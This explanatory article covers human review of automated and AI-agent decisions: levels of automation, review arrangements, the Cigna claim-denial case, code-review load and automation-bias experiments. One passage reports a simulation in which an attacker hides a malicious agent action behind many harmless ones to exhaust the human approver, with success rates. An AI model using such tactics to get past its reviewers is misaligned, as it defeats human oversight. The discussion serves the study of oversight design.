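# Human review of AI decisions: from approving each one to seeing only the exceptions

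## Ways a person can be involved in an automated decision

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check what an automated system decides, either before or after the decision takes effect. Loan officers check credit applications that software has scored, and programmers check the commands of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Many organisations start by requiring a person to approve every decision and relax the rule later, chiefly because the decisions become too numerous for people to read. They can relax it in several ways, which leave the person with very different powers, but the usual phrases, above all "human in the loop", blur the differences. Most of the terms that distinguish them come from older work on submersibles, aircraft and missile batteries.

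### The parts of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work behind a decision into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A bank's software might collect payslips and credit records entirely by itself, turn them into a risk score, and leave the choice to a loan officer, whose approval triggers an automatic payment. Calling this process "half automated" would not show which functions were left to a person.

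The officer in this example still makes the choice, but she bases it on the output of the earlier functions. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two displays for matching missiles to military missions. One gave planners detailed, lightly filtered data. The other showed the same information graphically while a search algorithm narrowed the options. In preliminary results, military users found that the detailed display gave them too much work and that the graphical one gave them too little detail to understand the problem completely. A human made the selection with both displays, so describing only who decides would have missed the difference between them.

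### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale is older and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people and computers might share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and set out ten levels of automation for doing so. The table below paraphrases the condensed list that later writers usually reproduce, and adds a right-hand column to show where the important break falls.

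| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
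| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action stands, and the person knows of it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action stands, and the person does not hear of it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action stands, and the person may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action stands |

At levels 5 and 6 the computer may run the same analysis, reach the same recommendation and show it on the same screen. But level 5 requires the supervisor's approval, whereas at level 6 the computer goes ahead unless she objects, even if she is away at lunch. From level 7 onwards she can no longer prevent an action, though she may be able to undo it. At level 8 the computer must still tell her what it has been doing if she asks. At level 9 its own criteria determine which actions it reports to her,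 so she will not hear of an error that those criteria miss.

In the Patriot air-defence missile system's semi-automatic mode, which Cummings and colleagues call "management by consent", an operator must approve a launch. In its automatic mode, "management by exception", the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues report that problems in the automatic mode are believed to have led to the incidents. The radar sometimes showed false targets, and 15 seconds was not enough time to sort these out or to find out by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

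Versions of the scale differ on how much time a person has to veto a decision. The condensed list allows the human "a restricted time to veto". In the fuller 1978 entry, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce in slightly altered form in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". These are rather different jobs, because a veto is only as useful as the checking a person can do in the time allowed.

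Johnson and colleagues also object that researchers have applied the scale too broadly. The original table was three pages long, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a true ranking. Fetching the options seems a lesser function than choosing among them, but whoever fetches them may have more power if they can filter the options and the chooser has no other way to learn what they were. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex working systems. The scale is still useful for recording who is permitted to do what at one step, but one should not expect it to predict whether anyone pays attention.

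### Four arrangements and one loan application

Organisations usually make the same kind of decision thousands of times, and they mostly involve people in one of four ways.

- **Confirm-each review**: no decision takes effect until a person has approved it.
- **Veto within a time limit**: each decision takes effect when a set period ends, unless a person stops it first.
- **Exception-only review**: the system's decisions take effect by themselves, except those it flags for a person. A **flag**, or escalation, is the signal that sends a case from the system to a person.
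- **After-the-fact audit**: a person examines decisions that have already taken effect, usually a sample of them.

In each arrangement, the reviewer may be able to **override** the system, which means replacing its decision with her own. The arrangements differ in when and for which cases she can do this, and in their **review burden**, the human time and attention they require.

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 12,000 euros. Her payslips show a seven-month gap, when she was on parental leave. The bank's software classifies the gap as unemployment and produces a refusal with high confidence. The refusal is a mistake, and a loan officer who looked at the file would probably see why.

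Under confirm-each review, the software drafts the refusal, but nothing reaches the applicant until the officer approves it. If he does nothing, the application waits in his queue and remains undecided. He sees every case, but not necessarily everything in it. If his screen shows only "employment: interrupted" and a score, he may never see the payslips themselves.

With a veto, the software puts the same draft in the same queue, but the refusal goes out after a set time, say two hours, unless the officer stops it. If he is in a meeting until then, it goes out without his seeing it. Unless the bank logs which files he opened, its records will look the same for a refusal he read and accepted as for one he never opened.

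Under exception-only review, most refusals go out immediately. Suppose a bank sets its software to flag for an officer only the applications on which its confidence is low. If the software refuses an applicant with high confidence, she gets the refusal within seconds and the officer never learns that she applied. If the officer does nothing, flagged applications wait for him while all the others proceed. He doesn't see the great majority of the bank's decisions, and the software's confidence determines which ones he does see.

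In an after-the-fact audit, the software also acts first, and it acts on every application. At the end of the month, an auditor draws one decision in fifty to review. If a loan refusal is among them, she can reverse it, though the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. If she does nothing, the refusal stands. She never sees the remaining decisions, but if she draws at random, the software doesn't affect which ones she misses.

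Banks can combine these, for instance by auditing a sample of the unflagged decisions. Some schemes fit none of the four neatly. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, proposes a system that consults a human with a very small probability each time it is about to act, and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have said. The person sees cases before they take effect, as in confirm-each review, but only a few, chosen at random rather than by a flag.

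### In, on and out of the loop

In the plainest use of the popular terms, a person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act without her, "on the loop" when she watches and may intervene, and "out of the loop" when she does neither. Confirm-each review therefore puts her in the loop, and a timed veto puts her on the loop. An audit falls somewhere between "on" and "out of" the loop, depending on whether intervening a month later counts.

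Writers do not consistently follow this usage. Arbital uses "in the loop" narrowly, to mean that the system does what a human tells it to do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use a much wider definition that includes people who give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data. By that definition, someone who labelled training examples two years ago was in the loop, even if she has never seen a live decision. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this breadth to the phrase's origins in three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses are used for training.

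"Out of the loop" is more confusing, because it can describe either how a system is designed or the state of the person using it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, adapts a four-level scale from an earlier paper and renames its top level, "complete autonomy", as "human-out-of-the-loop", meaning that the designers gave the human no part. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental study of a dynamic control task, uses the phrase for a performance problem in people who do have a part, and treats intermediate levels of automation as a possible remedy. These people have lost **situation awareness**, a person's current grasp of what the system is doing, why, and what will follow. A loan officer who approves every refusal without having understood any of them is out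 of the loop only in this second sense.

These phrases don't reliably describe how a person is involved, as exception-only review shows. The officer is in the loop only for flagged cases, since he cannot veto a decision he has not heard of. If a bank flags 2% of its applications, describing the whole process as having a human in the loop is wrong for the other 98%. "Management by exception" can also mislead. For the Patriot missile system, it means that the operator may veto any launch within seconds, but a reader who knows the phrase from an office would expect it to mean that only unusual cases come to the manager.

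### A scale for AI agents

The older scales described a single step by a computer. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, and recent writers have preferred to describe what its user does while it works. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent that must help its user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model, tools and assignment are the same at every level.

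As an **operator**, the user plans the research and the agent supplies search terms or summaries. As a **collaborator**, the user edits the agent's plan, divides the tasks with it and can take over its work at any time. As a **consultant**, the user lets the agent lead and offers preferences and expertise when it asks. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an **approver** only when it meets something it cannot resolve alone, such as a login page or a consequential action that needs a signature. An **observer** can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

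The example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim, that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability, because the agent has the same abilities at all five levels. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits this claim less well. An evaluator would run the agent on a set of tasks with no user, gradually add user involvement until the agent passes a set threshold, and assign the level based on the involvement it needed. But an agent can need its user either because its developers made it stop and ask or because it is not good enough to finish alone. The evaluator could not distinguish these cases from the pass rate and would have to check the logs.

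In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an "approver" is much closer to the person in exception-only review than to the one in confirm-each review, despite the name. The agent settles most questions itself and brings only certain ones to the user. This depends on the agent recognising those questions, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem because determining which actions are consequential may be hard. They call a user who must approve each proposed action before it runs an "operator", a role at the opposite end of the scheme.

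Other labels can also be confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, compares this scale with one that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, in which the roles describe the AI rather than the human. In the 2023 scale, "consultant" is level 2 and means an AI that plays a substantive part only when a human invokes it. In the 2025 scale, it is level 3 and means a human whom the agent asks for advice. "Collaborator" is level 3 in the 2023 scale and level 2 in the 2025 scale. A policy that permits "consultant-level" agents is therefore ambiguous unless it names its scale. The 2025 scale has nonetheless begun to enter risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that organisations build for internal use, adopts the five roles, places them in a tradition that starts with Sheridan and Verplank,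 and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. Its summary says the observer only monitors the agent, omitting the off-switch.

The vocabularies line up only roughly:

| Arrangement | Nearest of the ten levels | Usual loop phrase | Nearest role in the scale of Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm-each review | 5 | In the loop | Operator |
| Veto within a time limit | 6 | On the loop | No close match |
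| Exception-only review | 9 for the stream as a whole, 5 or lower for a flagged case | No settled phrase | Approver |
| After-the-fact audit | 7 or 8 | On or out of the loop | Observer, though an auditor may also reverse decisions |

### The clerk with a list of 200

Definitions are useful for cases that are hard to classify. For example, the bank's software might go through 1,000 applications, select 200 to grant, and list them with a button marked "approve". No money moves until a clerk clicks it. Does this count as confirm-each review?

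A clerk who approves a list of 200 loans with a single button is reviewing them as separate decisions only if she can refuse one, such as loan number 137, and let the others through. If she can only accept or reject the whole list, she is confirming a batch, and the software decides which particular people get loans, even though nobody gets paid without her. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Similarly, one click can count as human approval of any number of loans if the decision is defined broadly enough.

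The 800 applications missing from the list matter more. If the software refuses them automatically, those refusals take effect without anyone's approval, and the clerk cannot tell from her screen that they exist. This is a concrete example of the worry about whoever filters the options, because an applicant whom the software wrongly turns down never appears on the list the clerk checks. At best, the bank has confirm-each review of its grants, but nobody reviews its refusals.

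If the clerk clicks 200 separate times without reading anything, that is still confirm-each review, because the term describes only when decisions take effect. That doesn't make it **meaningful oversight**, which is review by someone who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. The law has its own definitions of meaningful oversight.

### Counting the errors

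Comparing the arrangements requires four more terms. A **miss** is a wrong decision that gets through, and a **false alarm** is a right decision that gets stopped or flagged. **Flag recall** is the share of all wrong decisions that the system flags. The **detection rate** is the share of the wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer catches. Both are percentages of errors found, but flag recall measures the software and the detection rate measures the reviewer.

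Some invented numbers will help. The bank's software decides 10,000 applications in a month and gets 300 of them wrong. It flags 500 applications, of which 180 are wrong and 320 are right. Flag recall is 180 out of 300, or 60%, and the 320 are false alarms. The officer reads all 500 and catches 135 of the 180 errors, a detection rate of 75%. The bank has then corrected 135 of its 300 errors:

share of errors caught = flag recall × detection rate = 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

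The other 165 are misses. The officer overlooked 45 that were in front of him. The remaining 120 never reached him, so he could not have caught them by being more careful.

Under confirm-each review, the officer reads every application, so the share of errors caught equals his detection rate. To do better than exception-only review, he would need to catch more than 45% of the errors while reading twenty times as many files. His detection rate may well be lower than the 75% he achieves on flagged applications, because errors are much rarer in the full set. More than one in three flagged applications is wrong, compared with 3 in 100 of all applications, so he would read long runs of correct decisions between errors.

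An audit of 500 applications drawn at random would contain about 15 errors, and an auditor with a detection rate of 75% would find about 11. That corrects few of the mistakes, but the audit covers unflagged applications, which contain the 120 errors the officer never sees. The officer's records omit the total of 300 errors, so the 135 corrections they show look like evidence of a working system. Until somebody checks a sample of the unflagged applications, the bank cannot estimate its flag recall.

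## How many decisions a person can review

The time an arrangement requires for review is easy to estimate. It is the number of cases people must see multiplied by the minutes it takes to check one properly. The attention required is harder to measure, but the time alone is often enough to rule out having a person confirm each decision.

### A claims office with ten reviewers

Imagine an insurer whose software decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A proper check means opening the file and comparing the bill with the policy, which takes four minutes. If a person must confirm every decision, the office needs

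10,000 claims × 4 minutes = 40,000 minutes, or about 667 hours a day.

Ten reviewers working seven hours each have 70 hours in total. If they review every claim, they have about 25 seconds for each decision. The office can respond to this limit in four ways.

It can let the queue grow. If reviewers keep to four minutes per claim, they get through 1,050 a day and the other 8,950 join the backlog. After 20 working days, 179,000 claims are waiting, and the same ten people would need another 170 days to clear them even if no new claims arrived. The 98% of claimants whose decisions were right also have to wait.

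The office can hire reviewers, but it needs 96 to do the job properly. Even if they never missed an error, each one they found would take three hours and twenty minutes of work, so hiring makes sense only if the average error costs more than that labor. If the software makes twice as many decisions next year, the office will need another 96 reviewers.

It can make the checks thinner. In 25 seconds a reviewer may notice a missing signature, but she can't read a medical report.

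The office can instead send reviewers fewer cases. Ten reviewers can properly check 1,050 claims, about one in ten. Whether this catches more errors than a brief check of every claim depends on how the office selects the exceptions. If the reviewers are as careful as the loan officer, they would catch about 16 errors in a random tenth of the claims. They would catch as many by spending 25 seconds on each of the 10,000 claims, even if they caught only 8% of the errors that way. If the office's flags were as good as the bank's, reviewers would have to catch 45% of the errors in the 25-second checks to do as well.

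### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, barely checked its software's decisions to deny claims, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. For certain tests and procedures, Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses it considered acceptable. Its software, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), turned down claims that did not match the list, and the company's medical directors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that fifty denials took ten seconds.

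According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 20,000 hours at the imaginary office's four minutes per claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

This case resembles that of the clerk with a list of 200 loans. A doctor signed every denial, so formally none took effect without human confirmation. The company let claims with matching codes through automatically and sent only the mismatches to a doctor, but there were still far too many for anyone to read.

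Before Cigna denied claims in batches, it often paid small bills because examining them would have cost more. A conventional denial required a nurse and then a medical director to look at the claim, and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Batch denials made it worthwhile to reject small claims too. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim, which is less than the cost of a conventional review. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. He also argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care.

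Nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He lost his first appeal, but seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the other denials were correct.

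Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments to physicians for common, relatively low-cost procedures. It said that the software matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. Whether code matching counts as AI makes little difference to the review burden, because the software still produced the decision and a doctor had about a second to check it. Cigna makes a better point on its fact page, which explains that a clinician can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. That is an easy way to fix a coding mistake, although the patient's own doctor has to notice the mistake.

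Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three plaintiffs also lost their remaining claims after Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not been the reason for their denials.

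The surviving claims include breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a benefit plan in its members' interest. The plan required a medical director to determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors controlled PxDx. Judge Drozd replied that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language, according to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025). But a judge mostly takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true on a motion to dismiss, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated federal benefits law.

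The case has not reached trial. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides also described a parallel class action in Connecticut and proposed that arguments over whether the California case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people.

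### A software company that used all four ways out

Cigna's critics had to rely on leaked records and former employees. Software development has a much more detailed record, because programming tools log who reviewed what and when. Programmers propose changes in pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes are added to the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The estimated effect of AI is the change in each developer's output after he or she started using the tools, minus the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

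Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, and some of their alternative methods give smaller ones. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the tools were not assigned at random. Reviewers had to deal with all the additional pull requests, whatever the cause.

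| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers probably had more than twice as much to read.

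All four of the claims office's options appear in these records. The company found more reviewers, though not enough, and stopped having people look at every change. Reviews also became less thorough. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The queue grew too. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for the company as a whole recovered sooner, but only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

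The number of commented reviews per person barely changed while the workload doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had limited time for close reading. Some approvals without comment may still have been careful, since a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing wrong.

The study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were not disproportionately likely to follow them with bug fixes. A defender of lighter review could reasonably conclude that much of the earlier checking had caught little of importance. The researchers see evidence only against a sudden drop in quality, and their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Code that nobody has read carefully may take longer than a few months to cause trouble. The company was also unusually well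 placed to adopt AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, and the study has no comparison company for the changes in review.

### What the oversight costs

Hiring enough reviewers is the obvious remedy, but the cost helps explain why companies avoid it. *Where AI agents pay off*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey that uses prices from July 2026, breaks down the variable costs of running an AI agent for customer service in a bank. Human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of these costs, and payments for the language model account for 20 to 25%.

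McKinsey also expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If both figures applied to the same agent, which McKinsey does not say, reviewing every run would make oversight cost five to ten times as much. The firm gives no method or data for either estimate, and they would not apply to work such as writing code, where it says model costs are much higher. Still, the estimates suggest why a manager who wants to save money would look for savings in human review before the model.

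McKinsey advises companies to redesign their processes so that fewer cases become exceptions and each review is simpler. This lowers costs whether or not it reduces errors. For example, a bank can halve its exceptions by improving the agent or by raising the threshold for sending cases to a reviewer, and both cut the cost of oversight by the same amount.

### How more review can catch less

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer works equally well at every hour of the day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops this assumption. In the paper, a guard is a program that decides whether an AI agent's next action may run immediately or must wait for a person's approval. A guard that escalates 500 actions a day may not be safer than one that escalates five, although most people would say it is. After 300 harmless requests, the reviewer may be clicking "approve" out of habit when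 the dangerous one arrives. This decline in attention as approval requests repeat is called approval fatigue.

Turan's model of the reviewer is a single formula. Her reliability *r*, the probability that she stops a dangerous action put in front of her, depends on how many reviews, ℓ, she has done:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. She catches every dangerous action in her first C reviews. Each further review lowers her chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 90% at her 30th review, 50% at her 50th, and 20% from her 65th onwards.

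He applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or publishing software, chosen mainly because they are hard to judge. He labelled 83 of them as requiring approval or as too dangerous to allow. Fixed rules and a language model gave every action a risk score, and the guard escalated actions that scored above a threshold. Turan varied the threshold to compare escalation rates. A dangerous action got through if the guard let it pass or the simulated reviewer failed to stop it.

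| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose a dangerous command is the 60th action of the day. If the guard has escalated every action before it, the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 0.3 by the time she sees it. If the guard let 20 of the earlier actions through, the command is only her 40th review and her reliability is 0.7. But any dangerous action among those 20 has certainly gone ahead.

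The result depends on the order of the cases. Even the most tired reviewer in this model stops one in five of the dangerous actions she sees, so extra reviews do harm only when they come before more dangerous cases. If she took the riskiest cases first, adding the rest to the end of her queue would never make things worse. A claims office could sort its cases this way, but it is much harder with an agent that needs permission for one step before it can propose the next. The model also assumes that the reviewer gets no rest and has no colleague to take over.

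These results come from a simulated reviewer with a fatigue curve whose shape Turan assumed, so they aren't evidence about real people. He says the advantage of escalating less follows from that assumption, and he proposes a study that would fit the curve to human reviewers. His simulated reviewer is also too accurate when fresh, since people make mistakes even at their first review. The table doesn't justify setting a guard to escalate 64% of actions. At that setting, 42% of the dangerous actions still get through, largely because the guard is weak on such difficult cases.

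The simulation does show how much the results depend on what is assumed about the reviewer. In a separate calculation with the same actions, Turan assumed that human review was perfect and penalized letting through the worst actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty was then to escalate almost everything. People who disagree about how much an agent should ask may simply be making different assumptions about the reviewer.

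The idea is older than AI agents that run commands. Researchers on "learning to defer" train a model to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert. Turan writes that most of them assumed the expert's accuracy never changes. He credits an earlier system, FALCON, with modeling an expert who tires, using fatigue curves based on psychology. Another, DeCCaF, keeps each expert's error rate constant but limits how many cases each can take and treats some mistakes as worse than others. The claims office's 70 hours are a limit like DeCCaF's, while FALCON models how the reviewer tires during those hours. Turan claims only to have combined such ideas and measured them for agents' actions.

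If a reviewer's attention does run out, an attacker can exhaust it on purpose. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among their concerns in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Turan simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the reviewer's capacity is 25 and the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalates 26%, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has sent about 100. By 250, her fatigue reaches its maximum and the attack succeeds about 80% of the time. The comparison assumes that both guards escalate the malicious action, but an attacker who can make it look routine to the more permissive guard doesn't need to tire the reviewer.

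## Complacency and automation bias

Turan had to assume how fast his simulated reviewer's attention declines. Psychologists have measured how real people, usually students or pilots in a flight simulator, behave when a machine does most of the work. They have found two problems that can affect even a rested reviewer with a short queue.

**Automation complacency** means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. **Automation bias** means using the system's output in place of one's own search for evidence, which leads a person to follow its errors or overlook them. A loan officer who opens one file in fifty when she should open one in ten is complacent. A colleague shows automation bias if he opens every file but, after seeing "refuse" at the top, reads only until he finds something to support it. The two often occur together, and *Complacency and bias in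 human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, explains both with a single model of attention.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), most definitions of complacency have three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. Some researchers object to including bad performance, because it makes the definition circular. An officer who never opens a file is just as complacent in a month when the software makes no mistakes. The norm is a bigger problem, because anyone who calls a reviewer complacent has to say how much checking would have been enough.

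### Trust, tiredness, long watches and rare targets

Trust is an attitude, while complacency is a behaviour. An officer may trust the software and still check it because her manager insists, or distrust it and skip the check because she has forty other files. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online and found that their attitudes to monitoring predicted how often they said they would check a machine in hypothetical situations (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency). Including these attitudes improved on predictions from measures of trust in machines alone. The survey did not measure how often people actually checked.

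Fatigue, including approval fatigue, comes from effort and passes with rest. It affects someone who marks exam papers by hand as much as someone who supervises software.

Attention also declines over a long watch, even when the work is light. In an experiment published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. The University of Chichester reports that its researcher Dr Sharpe found a similar decline in lifeguards, who detected less after only 10 to 30 minutes of monitoring. Experienced lifeguards did better than novices, but they declined too. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) goes further and argues that perfect sustained attention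 is theoretically impossible for humans.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner. This **low-prevalence effect** may also apply to the bank's loan officer, since 36% of flagged applications were wrong but only 1.3% of unflagged ones were (120 out of 9,500). However, reading a loan file is a different task from searching a picture.

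Mackworth's watchers and Wolfe's searchers had no automated help. An experimenter can measure the effect of automation only by giving people the same events to detect with and without it.

### When the machine is silent and when it is wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such a comparison in 1999. It separates two kinds of error. An **omission error** occurs when the system gives no warning of a problem and the person doesn't notice it either. A **commission error** occurs when the system gives a wrong instruction and the person follows it, although other evidence contradicts it. (Merritt and colleagues define an omission differently, as a failure to act on an accurate signal, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

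*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The eight flights lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong prompt for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

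| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 with no prompt from the aid | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups had the same gauges and the same joystick task, so a long watch or a rare target cannot explain the difference between 41% and 3%. The students with the aid watched less closely for events it did not announce.

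People quote these two percentages more often than the last row of the table, which favours the aid. Students who had it made about 11 errors in 100 events, compared with about 16 for those without it. More than half of those 11 errors fell on the 12 events where the aid failed. A manager who counts total errors would keep the aid, and could reasonably do so. An accident investigator, who arrives only after the aid has failed, would see people overlooking a gauge that was in plain view. (Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events as noticing them, even a wrong one, so she scored them more leniently than the rest.)

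Professional pilots follow wrong prompts too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

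In confirm-each review, the reviewer always sees a recommendation, so the typical danger is a commission error, in which she signs a wrong refusal that the software drafted. Exception-only review limits this danger to the flagged cases. In the rest, the absence of a flag implies that nothing needs the officer's attention, just as the silence of Skitka's aid implied to the students that no gauge was in the red. The bank's 120 unflagged errors are all of this kind.

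The students could see the gauges, but the loan officer's screen may show him only flagged files. In that case, his failure to check the other files is part of the bank's design, whereas he may be complacent if he can open them but never does. He can also miss a problem in a flagged file, because a flag that reads "income unclear" directs him to the payslips and away from a mistake in the list of debts.

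### Wrong suggestions to radiologists, physicians and puzzle solvers

Experience partly protects people from commission errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions, making them correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

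| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

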